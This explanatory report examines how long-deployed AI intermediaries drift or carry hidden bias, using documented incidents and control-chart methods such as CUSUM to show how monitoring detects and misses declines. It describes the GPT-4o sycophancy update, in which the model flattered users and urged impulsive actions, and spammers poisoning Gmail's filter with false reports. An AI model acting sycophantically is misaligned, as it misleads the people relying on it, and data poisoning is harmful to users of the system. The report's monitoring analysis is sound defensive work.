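# Detecting slow drift and hidden bias in long-deployed AI intermediaries

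## What is an AI intermediary, and how can it change without anyone noticing?

An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between people and the information or decisions they depend on. Examples include spam filters, content moderators, recommender systems, answering assistants and clinical triage tools. Many run for years, and they can become less accurate, more biased or corrupted in steps so small that no single output looks wrong.

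Manufacturers and drug regulators faced a similar problem long before AI. Factories use control charts to track a product's measurements over time and flag any that fall outside the usual range. Drug regulators collect reports of harm after a medicine reaches the market, because some harms are too rare or too slow to show up in trials. Both methods help people find patterns that they couldn't see in a single case. How well these methods work for AI intermediaries depends on how the systems change and what a monitor can compare them with.

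### Three intermediaries

In *Lecture I*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) uses the term "algorithmic intermediaries" for the computational systems through which people now connect, from search engines and social media to chatbots and email. Lazar focuses on intermediaries that actively shape the relations they carry, rather than only passing on messages, and that can adjust in real time. A change in such a system therefore alters what people read or how others treat them, even if nobody on either side acts differently.

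A spam filter is the oldest and simplest case. It sorts each incoming message into the inbox or the spam folder. Kumaran (2022), a product manager for security at Google's email service Gmail, wrote that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much legitimate mail the filter blocks by mistake. According to Lichtenberg (2026), Gmail has 3 billion users, and Google wants to turn the inbox into a "proactive" assistant, which would do much more than sort mail.

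A news recommender chooses and ranks stories for each reader, usually based on what that reader and similar readers opened before. Its errors are harder to define. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), an overview of systems that face changing data, gives the example of a user who gets a poor film recommendation but may not know which of two films they would have liked more.

A clinical triage tool helps a nurse decide how urgently a patient needs care. The tool in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a study of emergency departments in the United States, uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems to estimate the risk of three outcomes: critical care (which includes death in hospital), emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next, and admission. It converts these risks into a recommended level from 1, the most urgent,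 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and an explanation within seconds, and can overrule it. It becomes clear only later, if at all, whether the recommendation was right, because the level assigned to the patient also affects their care.

### How an intermediary changes

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in its behaviour, or in how well its outputs fit the world. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how well models perform as data change over the years, gives the standard definitions of three types, where X is an input, such as an email, and Y is the correct answer, such as "spam". In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes, but the correct answer to each input stays the same. In label shift, the share of each answer P(Y) changes. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer.

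These definitions describe the world around the system, so they don't easily cover changes made by an engineer who edits the software or a spammer who tampers with the training data. For monitoring, sorting changes by their source is more useful, and there are at least five sources.

**The inputs change.** Spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, and *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early paper, found that both the amount and the content of spam drift. *SpamDam* (2024) tested four detectors of text-message spam on messages from later periods. The share of spam they caught fell at very different rates, so a model's age alone is a poor guide to how far it has decayed. Equipment changes can also alter the inputs. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of an expert group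 at the UK medicines regulator, describes an AI system for breast cancer screening. A software update to the mammography equipment altered the images slightly, and the rate at which women were recalled for further tests tripled, although the AI model had not changed.

An AI intermediary's overall error rate can change just because the mix of cases it handles changes. Suppose a filter lets through 5% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail. If spam grows from a quarter of all mail to half, the share of messages the filter gets wrong rises from 2% to 3%, even though its error rate for each kind of message stays the same.

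**The right answers change.** When a medical body revises the threshold for diagnosing a disease, some patients with the same test results belong in a different category. People also change their minds about what counts as spam. A system that keeps giving its old answers becomes wrong. This is hard for a monitor to detect because the inputs and outputs can both look the same as before.

**The operator may alter the system** by replacing the model, moving a decision threshold or editing the software around the model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained for six weeks about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company traced the problem to three changes to the product, while the weights of the underlying model (the numbers that training produces) had stayed the same. A check on the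 model alone would therefore have missed the cause.

**A retrained system can learn from data that it has influenced.** Rotalinti and colleagues describe how this can begin with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert leads staff to treat a patient early, and the treatment changes the patient's condition, the tests doctors order and the link between early signs and the eventual diagnosis. If the treatment works, the hospital's records show a patient who had alarming signs but no sepsis. A new version of the model, trained on such records, may then rate the same signs as less dangerous. The European Research Council's *News beyond the echo chamber* describes research on a loop in news, where readers' reactions, editors' decisions and recommender systems continuously influence one another. Such loops can correct themselves as well as reinforce a bias,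 so a loop is a reason to watch a system but does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

**Someone corrupts the data.** Filters that learn from user reports are vulnerable to false ones. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), drawing on experience fighting abuse at Google, wrote that advanced spammer groups regularly reported large amounts of spam as legitimate to shift what Gmail's filter treats as spam. The post reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. In gradual poisoning, attackers pursue the same aim by making small changes to the data over time, so that no single batch stands out.

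In practice, these causes act together. Rotalinti and colleagues consider it an open problem to work out how much each one contributes to a decline, even when the causes are known. Drift also varies in speed. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens in a single step, from gradual drift, in which old and new patterns coexist for a while, and incremental drift, which moves slightly at every step. In health care, Rotalinti and colleagues suggest 5 to 10 years as a reference point for a gradual change and days or weeks for an abrupt one. A small abrupt change can be just as hard to see as a slow one because it is small relative to ordinary variation.

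### Why users miss the change

The people who deal with an intermediary every day are mostly not well placed to notice that it has become worse, partly because each output looks plausible. A story near the top of a news feed looks like a reasonable choice, and a triage level of 3 looks reasonable for many patients who should have had a 2. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a study of what happens to information as language models pass it on, warns that readers may trust fluent text more than it deserves if they take polish as a sign of credibility. This warning applies to any assistant whose style stays smooth while its accuracy falls.

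Quality also varies when nothing has changed. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that AI systems can behave differently under the same input conditions. A user who gets a bad answer one day and a good one the next learns very little about the trend. Operators have the same trouble with large numbers of complaints. Anthropic wrote that the early reports about Claude Code were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

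Drift is also hard to notice because each person sees only a small share of the outputs. Someone who receives 50 messages a day through a filter with a 2% error rate sees about one error a day. If the rate rises to 2.5%, they see one extra error every four days, which is well within normal chance variation. Across a million such users, the same rise produces 250,000 extra errors a day. Rao and colleagues take up this problem from earlier work on incident reporting, which asked how a reporting system could register a harm spread over thousands of people who might each not notice it. Many errors also leave the user nothing to notice, such as when a recommender never shows them a story.

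The operator has all the outputs but may not know which ones are wrong. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST report complained of a lack of reliable correct answers to check outputs against, and some asked whether anyone had established a baseline of performance.

### Baselines, alarms and delays

A baseline is a record of normal behaviour used to judge later behaviour. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter on industrial methods, describes two phases. Engineers first use historical data to calculate the limits within which measurements normally fall, investigate any points outside them, and recalculate the limits if necessary. They then compare each new measurement with the limits as it arrives.

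Chance alone will sometimes push a measurement over the limit and cause a false alarm, which is an alarm that goes off when nothing has changed. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines the average run length as the expected number of observations until an alarm, assuming that no change occurs. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* calculates that this is about 370 points on a standard control chart. That means a false alarm about once a year with one point a day, or about every six hours with one point a minute. Because this is an average, the first false alarm may come much sooner.

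The detection delay is the number of observations, or the time, between a real change and the alarm. Shortening it usually also shortens the average run length, so false alarms become more frequent. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated stream of measurements. After the 500th measurement, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), a shift too small to see in a plot. A detector that adds up evidence over time raised the alarm 60 measurements later. Halving its threshold would have caught the change much sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at measurement 112. These numbers come from a single simulated run, and another run could give quite different ones.

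It is hard to detect a decline quickly while also avoiding false alarms. A short run of bad luck looks like the first days of a real decline, and only more observations can distinguish them. An operator who wants fewer false alarms has to require more evidence before each alarm, and if the decline is real, the system keeps making decisions while that evidence is collected.

### Faults that were there from the start

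Change detection finds departures from a baseline but doesn't show whether the baseline was any good. Engineers call a process "in control" when it stays within its usual limits, and NIST's *What to do if "In Control" but Unacceptable?* explains that this only means the process is statistically predictable. For example, a machine that drills every hole two millimetres too wide is still in control by this definition.

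A monitor that compares a system with its own past can also miss hidden bias, a systematic tilt against a group or towards a viewpoint that shows only when many outputs are compared. Suppose a triage tool has underrated the risk to older patients since the day a hospital installed it. The underrating is part of the baseline, so the monitor won't raise an alarm while it stays at the same level, but may well raise one if someone corrects it. Finding such a fault requires a standard from outside the system's own history, such as what later happened to the patients, or a comparison between patients who differ in age and little else. Industrial practice also separates these two kinds of check. Control charts compare a process with its past, while a "capability" study compares it with the specification the product has to meet.

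The line between the two kinds of fault depends on when the operator records the baseline. If poisoning has already begun by then, its early effects count as normal. An operator who records a new baseline every month has a similar problem, because each new baseline includes any slow drift that has already happened.

### A running example

A hypothetical filter judges 1 million items a day and gets 2% of them wrong. That is too many decisions to check them all, so every day the operator picks 500 at random, or one in 2,000, for trusted reviewers to check. These 500 decisions are the audit sample, and the 2% error rate is the baseline.

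The operator sets the alarm threshold for an average run length of 1 million audited items between false alarms, or about 5.5 years at 500 items a day. The threshold is this strict because each alarm sets off an investigation, and staff who have investigated several false alarms are likely to take the next one less seriously. If the error rate then creeps above 2%, the important measures are how many days pass before the alarm and how many wrong decisions the filter makes in that time.

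## How long have real changes gone unnoticed?

In the cases below, companies took between four days and about five months to fix a change that had made an AI product worse. Most of these changes were sudden, and quality fell for some users as soon as an engineer released them. The drop was hard to notice because it affected only part of the traffic or some aspect of the product that nobody was measuring. The evidence on slow drift comes mainly from medicine, where researchers can run an old model on later patients' records and compare its predictions with what happened.

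### An update that users liked in the tests

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its assistant ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours.

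Before release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those for the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

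The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings as evidence that the update was good. If people reward agreeable answers, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and testing on their ratings makes the change look like an improvement. A larger test would have had the same bias while making OpenAI more confident in the result.

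### Bugs that reached only some requests

The GPT-4o update reached everyone who used the model, and anyone could see the flattery in a single conversation. Narrower faults last longer. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status-page notices, describes two overlapping bugs. One lowered the quality of a "small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and its impact grew from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. The company's postmortem, published on 17 September, covers three issues.

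The Sonnet 4 bug was active for 24 days before its impact grew. Anthropic opened a public incident only in the first days of September and repaired both bugs within about a week, so most of the delay came before the company knew what it was looking for. It said that detailed user reports helped it find and isolate the bugs.

The running example shows why a narrow fault can go unnoticed for a month. Suppose a bug affects 1% of the filter's items and raises the error rate on those items from 2% to 20%. The overall error rate rises only to 2.18%. Over 30 days, reviewers check 15,000 random items and should find about 327 errors instead of 300. Chance alone moves that count by about 17 in either direction, so the extra 27 errors are weak evidence of a fault, even though the bug has by then caused 54,000 additional mistakes. Among the 150 audited items that the bug affected, reviewers would find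 about 30 errors instead of the usual 3, but only an operator who thinks to examine those items separately will notice the increase.

### Three changes to a coding assistant

The decline in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026 involved several of these difficulties. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes, each of which the company's tests missed for a different reason.

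On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium because long thinking had made the program appear frozen for some users. Tests did detect slightly lower intelligence on most tasks, along with much shorter waits, and Anthropic considered this a good trade. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, yet most of them stayed on the default even after the company made the setting easier to find. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April. A more sensitive detector would not have shortened the delay, which came from a wrong judgement about what users wanted.

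On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that should have deleted the assistant's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the assistant kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

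The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

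A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose the assistant normally solves 80% of the tasks in a 500-task coding test. If each run uses a fresh random set of tasks, chance typically moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points and the difference between two runs by about 2.5. A real fall of 3 points is only slightly larger than that. Reducing the chance variation in the difference to 1 point would take about 3,200 tasks per run. Using the same tasks before and after a change helps, because the comparison no longer depends on whether one run drew harder tasks.

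The three changes reached different users on different dates, and Anthropic writes that together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Several sudden changes can therefore look like slow drift to users. The company began investigating in early March, but at first neither its internal use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, measured the decline without judging whether any code was correct. InfoQ reports that she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or changing a file) and found that Claude had moved from researching first to editing first. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found. People who watch the assistant work can notice such a shift and correct it. But a commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in automated workflows, a drop in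 quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

### A ranking fault that engineers had already noticed

Facebook's News Feed recommender is supposed to push down posts that fact-checkers have debunked, along with other objectionable material. In autumn 2021 it stopped doing this reliably. Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months* reports that the fault affected as much as half of all News Feed views, and that views of debunked misinformation rose by up to 30%. According to Business Insider, engineers first noticed the problem in October and resolved it on 11 March 2022.

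In this case, the engineers noticed the symptom early but took months to fix the problem. A monitor that alerted them a week sooner would have done little to shorten the total time unless they could also have found the cause sooner.

### The delays compared

The dates in the table come from the companies, except for Facebook's, which come from press reports. "Confirmed" means the company had established that there was a problem, even if it didn't yet know the cause.

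| Case | Onset | First user complaints | Confirmed | Repaired | Onset to repair | Traffic affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | Within three days | 27 April | 28–29 April | About 5 days | All GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT after the rollout |
| Claude Sonnet 4, first bug | 5 August 2025 | No date given | Early September | 4 September | 30 days | "A small percentage" of requests, more from 29 August |
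| Claude Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, second bug | 26 August 2025 | No date given | Early September | 5 September | 10 days | Some requests |
| Claude Code, lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | Soon after release | Known trade-off, reversed after complaints | 7 April | 34 days | Users on the default setting, who were the majority |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Not separable from earlier complaints | By 10 April | 10 April | 15 days | Sessions resumed after an hour idle |
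| Claude Code, length limits | 16 April 2026 | Not separable from earlier complaints | By 20 April | 20 April | 4 days | No share given |
| Facebook News Feed ranking | Autumn 2021 | None reported | October 2021 | 11 March 2022 | About 5 months | Up to half of views |

The four-day repair was partly luck. Engineers were already looking for the cause of older complaints when the length limits were released, and they found the new fault during that search. Otherwise, a 3% drop that weeks of testing had missed might have lasted much longer. The repair dates also come from the companies themselves. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who found the length instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

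### Why the table understates the problem

Such a table can include only faults that someone has discovered. If a system has ten faults, and users find six within a month while four stay hidden for years, a list of the known faults will show six delays of less than a month and omit the four longest. The table therefore can't show the typical delay for all faults or how long the longest delays are.

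A fault also has to become public. *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) notes that the Facebook case became public because The Verge, a technology news site, obtained an internal report. Even a public notice may give few details. *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), OpenAI's notice about its model GPT-6.1 Sol, listed three affected services when it was opened on 27 October 2026, but gave no start date, cause or share of requests affected.

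The kind of product matters too. Five of the seven rows concern Claude, and three of those concern a coding assistant, whose users often find out quickly whether the code works. Complaints contributed to most of the discoveries. People who read a ranked feed or receive a triage level seldom have such clear grounds to complain.

Slow changes are especially likely to be missing from a table, since they may have no onset date to list. OpenAI's investigation of its coding assistant, Codex, in autumn 2025 came close to such a case. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team reported finding no single large fault that would explain a consistent decline. The team suspected a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time, some of them encouraged by new features.

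### Slow decline in clinical models

Researchers can avoid part of this selection effect by training a model on old records, leaving it unchanged and testing it on later ones. They can then see a decline even if nobody complained. In one such study, Young and Steele used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland hospitals, dated 2016 to 2018, to predict at emergency admission whether a patient would die in hospital. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in their review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, report that the study followed its four best models for 2.5 years. The models stayed effective for more than a year after training, then needed retraining as their performance gradually fell. Ten-fold cross-validation, a standard check that repeatedly holds back a tenth of the data for testing, was a poor guide to how long they would last, because records from the training period can't show what later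 patients will be like.

The measured decline can be much larger. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) built replicas of commercial sepsis-prediction models and tested them on public patient records. They measured the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. One replica's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, an average of about 0.02 a year, which left it almost useless. This was the most striking decline among several models, and a replica's results don't show how the commercial product performed in hospitals.

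A model's AUC can stay stable while its risk estimates become less accurate. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the true rates. A doctor who treats everyone above a predicted risk of 10% would then treat too many or too few patients.

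The most detailed figures come from heart surgery in the United Kingdom. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, used the records of 227,087 adults from 42 hospitals, of whom 2.76% died in hospital. They trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on 69,891 operations from January 2017 to March 2019. The fitted trend lines imply these changes in AUC over the 27 months:

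| Model | AUC at the start | Change per year | AUC after 27 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.839 | −0.005 | 0.829 |
| XGBoost | 0.843 | −0.008 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression | 0.831 | −0.011 | 0.806 |
| Neural network | 0.831 | −0.017 | 0.793 |

XGBoost began with the best AUC but ended below the random forest, another method that combines many decision trees. A hospital that chose its model on the 2017 results would not have had the best one by this measure two years later. The decline was uneven, with drops in late 2017, the summer of 2018 and early 2019, at about the same times as sharp shifts in the mix of operations, such as the share that were urgent.

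Whether the loss matters to patients is less clear. Dong and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs correctly identified high-risk patients against false warnings. They extended the trends to January 2030 and judged the projected loss clinically significant for the neural network but not for XGBoost. The projection assumes a trend measured over 27 months will continue in a straight line for more than ten years.

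Some of the very small p-values the study reports for the decline overstate the evidence. To compare early 2017 with early 2019, Dong and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of the patients and treated the score from each as a separate observation. Drawing more resamples lowers the p-value in such a test without adding any patients. XGBoost's score on the study's combined performance measure fell by 0.029 between the first quarters of 2017 and 2019. Across resamples of the whole test period, the score varied by about 0.005. One quarter contains about a ninth of those patients, so its score should vary by roughly 0.015, and the difference between two quarters by about 0.021. The measured drop is only 1.4 times that. A real decline is plausible, but chance may explain much of the drop. Even across all 42 hospitals, three months of operations included only about 200 deaths, or about five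 per hospital.

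## How do control charts detect a small change?

A control chart summarizes a stream of measurements as one number, updates that number as new measurements arrive, and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The common charts differ mainly in how much weight they give to older measurements. In the running example, with 500 audits a day and a 2% error rate, reviewers find an average of 10 errors a day, and the count typically varies by about 3 by chance. A rise in the error rate to 2.5% adds only 2.5 errors a day, which is too few to detect from a single day's count, so a chart has to combine counts from many days.

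### From single days to running averages

Walter Shewhart's chart, which dates from the 1920s and 1930s, tests each day separately. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* explains that it takes a sample of fixed size, compares the sample's average with a limit, and then starts afresh. If the operator of the filter raises an alarm on any day with 22 or more errors, chance alone will cause a false alarm about every 4.5 years. When the error rate doubles to 4%, the chart takes about three days to react. When it rises to 2.5%, the chart takes about 116 days on average, because each day has less than a 1% chance of reaching 22 errors and the chart doesn't add errors from earlier days. Xie and colleagues note that Shewhart's chart has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, which makes it a good choice for large, sudden failures.

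The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps some of the past. Its update is

Z(n) = λX(n) + (1 − λ)Z(n−1),

where X(n) is the latest measurement and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast old measurements fade. With daily error rates and λ = 0.1, today's rate has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9%, and the last ten days together about 65%. The error rate on one day typically varies by 0.63 percentage points, but this average varies by only 0.14. A rise of half a point is therefore smaller than the usual daily variation, but 3.5 times the usual variation of the average once the average has caught up. Catching up takes time, and a smaller λ smooths more but reacts more slowly. The chart also discounts old evidence at a fixed rate, even when weeks of it point the same way.

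### How much evidence one item carries

A chart can detect a small change better if it scores each item by how strongly it points to a change. The standard score is the log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of how much more likely the observation is under the changed behaviour than under normal behaviour. Suppose the operator wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%. An error is twice as likely after the change, so it scores log(4/2) = +0.693. A correct decision is slightly less likely, so it scores log(96/98) = −0.0206, and it takes 34 correct decisions to cancel one error.

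The average score per item after the change is the KL divergence. For a rise to 4%, it is

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.0079.

If nothing has changed, the average score is about −0.0063, so a running total of the scores tends to fall. The total tends to rise after the change.

For a rise to 2.5%, an error scores only +0.223 and a correct decision −0.0051. Weighted by how often each occurs, these scores almost cancel, leaving a KL divergence of 0.00059. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so a rise half as large takes about four times as many items to detect.

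### CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts by hand

A plain running total has a flaw. After a good year it would be far below zero, and a real decline would first have to make up all that ground. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed restarting the total from zero whenever it turned negative. The result is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM:

W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + log-likelihood ratio of item n).

The alarm goes off when W(n) reaches a threshold h. CUSUM gives full weight to all the evidence since W(n) was last zero and discards everything before it. After an alarm, the item just after that last zero is an estimate of when the change began, which helps identify the software release or data update to investigate.

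The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure deals with the unknown starting point differently. For each item at which the change could have begun, it multiplies the likelihood ratios of all items since then, and it adds up these products. CUSUM in effect uses only the largest product. The sum also has a simple update:

R(n) = (1 + R(n−1)) × likelihood ratio of item n.

The table shows how three charts change over ten audited items, with scores for a rise in the error rate from the normal 2% to 4%. The EWMA starts at 2% and updates after every item, with λ = 0.1.

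| Item | Decision | Score | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | −0.02 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| 2 | Correct | −0.02 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.6% |
| 3 | Error | +0.69 | 0.69 | 5.9 | 11.5% |
| 4 | Correct | −0.02 | 0.67 | 6.7 | 10.3% |
| 5 | Correct | −0.02 | 0.65 | 7.6 | 9.3% |
| 6 | Error | +0.69 | 1.35 | 17.2 | 18.4% |
| 7 | Correct | −0.02 | 1.32 | 17.8 | 16.5% |
| 8 | Correct | −0.02 | 1.30 | 18.4 | 14.9% |
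| 9 | Correct | −0.02 | 1.28 | 19.0 | 13.4% |
| 10 | Correct | −0.02 | 1.26 | 19.6 | 12.0% |

The four correct decisions at the end cut the EWMA by a third but barely move the CUSUM, which would need 62 more correct decisions in a row to return to zero. A λ of 0.1 per item is far too high for errors this rare. The Shiryaev-Roberts total rises even on correct decisions, because each new item adds another possible starting point for the change. Without any errors, it would level off at 48.

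If nothing has changed, the Shiryaev-Roberts total grows by exactly 1 per item on average, so it takes at least a million items on average to reach a threshold of 1 million. CUSUM is the logarithm of the largest term in the same sum, so it can't reach log(1 million) = 13.8 any sooner. Setting the CUSUM threshold to the logarithm of the desired average run length therefore guarantees at least that many items, on average, before a false alarm. In the table, CUSUM is still far below 13.8, and it would need 20 errors in a row to get there from zero.

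Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) compared CUSUM with Shiryaev-Roberts in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, they found that CUSUM detects changes faster on average when they come soon after monitoring begins, and Shiryaev-Roberts is faster when they come much later. This favours Shiryaev-Roberts for a system that has run well for years, although their delays are the same to a first approximation.

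### The shortest possible delay

No chart can be fastest for every possible time of change, so a fair comparison needs a standard. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, chose the worst case: the longest average delay over all times at which the change could happen and all the data that could have come before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives when the total is at zero. Among all charts with at least a given average run length, Lorden showed that the shortest worst-case delay is about

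log(average run length) / KL divergence,

and that CUSUM attains it. Both statements are about the limit as the average run length becomes very large. In 1986, George Moustakides proved a stronger result, restated in *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012). CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for any average run length, not just very large ones, provided the operator sets the threshold to give exactly that run length.

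The reason for the limit is that data produced by a real change can also occur by chance. Suppose a chart usually raises the alarm within m items of a change. Over those m items, the evidence adds up to about m × KL, which means the data are about e^(m × KL) times as likely with the change as without it. Data like these will therefore also turn up about once in every e^(m × KL) blocks of m items when nothing has changed. The chart has only the data to go on, so it must raise an alarm then too. Its average run length can't be much more than m × e^(m × KL) items, or in logarithms:

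log(average run length) ≤ m × KL + log(m), roughly.

For a very long average run length, log(m) is small compared with the other terms. Dropping it and solving for m gives Lorden's formula.

### How long the filter's operator has to wait

With an average run length of 1 million audited items, the formula gives a detection delay of 13.8 / 0.00059, or about 23,400 items, for a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.5%. At 500 audits a day, that is 47 days. A rise to 4% takes about 1,740 items, or 3.5 days, to detect. The smaller rise causes more extra errors before the alarm, about 235,000 (5,000 a day for 47 days) compared with about 70,000 (20,000 a day for 3.5 days).

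These figures are cautious because they use the safe threshold of 13.8, which is much stricter than necessary for such a small change. The guarantee behind it treats every item as a fresh chance of a false alarm, although totals that start at neighbouring items are almost the same. A standard approximation, which treats the running total as a continuous random path, puts the actual average run length at nearly 2 billion items, or about 10,000 years. An operator who sets the threshold by simulation could lower it to about 6.3 and still average 1 million items between false alarms. The delay would then be about 9,000 items, or 18 days.

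This doesn't contradict Lorden's result, because 1 million items is too short a run for log(m) to be negligible when the change is this small. The full inequality allows a delay of about 8,000 items. The tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) similarly warns that, for a related procedure, the simple delay formula can be a poor estimate unless false alarms are very rare. The 47 days are still useful as an upper planning figure and for rough comparisons.

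The next table compares Shewhart's daily chart with two CUSUM charts whose thresholds match the target run length. All delays are approximate.

| Chart | Rise to 2.5% | Rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, alarm at 22 errors a day | 116 days | 3 days |
| CUSUM with scores for a rise to 2.5% | 18 days | 3 days |
| CUSUM with scores for a rise to 4% | 54 days | 2 days |

Designing CUSUM for the small change adds about one day to the delay if the change is large, but designing it for the large change triples the delay if the change is small. This is because CUSUM's running total still tends to fall at a 2.5% error rate, so only a chance run of errors sets off the alarm. *Change Detection Algorithms* lists three ways to choose the size when little is known about it: use the smallest change that could occur, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. For a filter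 like this one, the smallest change that would matter is usually the best choice.

### What shortens the wait

Loosening the threshold requires no extra audits, but it shortens the delay only a little. The delay depends on the logarithm of the average run length, so accepting ten times as many false alarms cuts it only from 47 days to 39. Doubling the audits to 1,000 a day cuts it to about 25 days, with no more false alarms per year than before. When thresholds are set by simulation, accepting ten times as many false alarms helps more, cutting the delay from 18 days to about 11. Doubling the audits instead shortens it slightly more, without adding false alarms.

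Eliminating reviewers' mistakes can help about as much as doubling the number of audits. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 2% of the filter's correct decisions as errors. The recorded error rate then rises from 3.96% to 4.45% instead of from 2% to 2.5%, the KL divergence falls by almost half, and the 47 days become 91.

The gain is larger when a fault affects only some items and the operator charts those separately. In the earlier example, a bug raises the error rate on 1% of items from 2% to 20%. By Lorden's formula, a chart of the overall error rate would take about 344 days to detect the bug. A chart of only the affected items, with the same threshold, would take about 46 audits, or nine days at five audits a day. But the operator rarely knows in advance which items to separate, and each additional chart adds false alarms.

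### When the assumptions fail

The calculations assume that items are independent, that the operator knows the normal error rate, and that the change happens all at once and has a known size. Gradual changes take longer to detect because they provide little evidence at first.

Errors in a spam filter are not fully independent, since one campaign can send thousands of similar messages past it. Random auditing reduces this problem. If one item in 2,000 is audited, a campaign of 1,000 missed messages adds only half an error to the audit on average. Auditing doesn't remove swings that affect a whole day, such as a different mix of mail at weekends, and these can cause more false alarms than the formulas predict. According to *Beyond boundaries*, the statistician Tze Leung Lai extended the delay bound to dependent data in 1998. His version replaces the KL divergence with the long-run average evidence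 per item.

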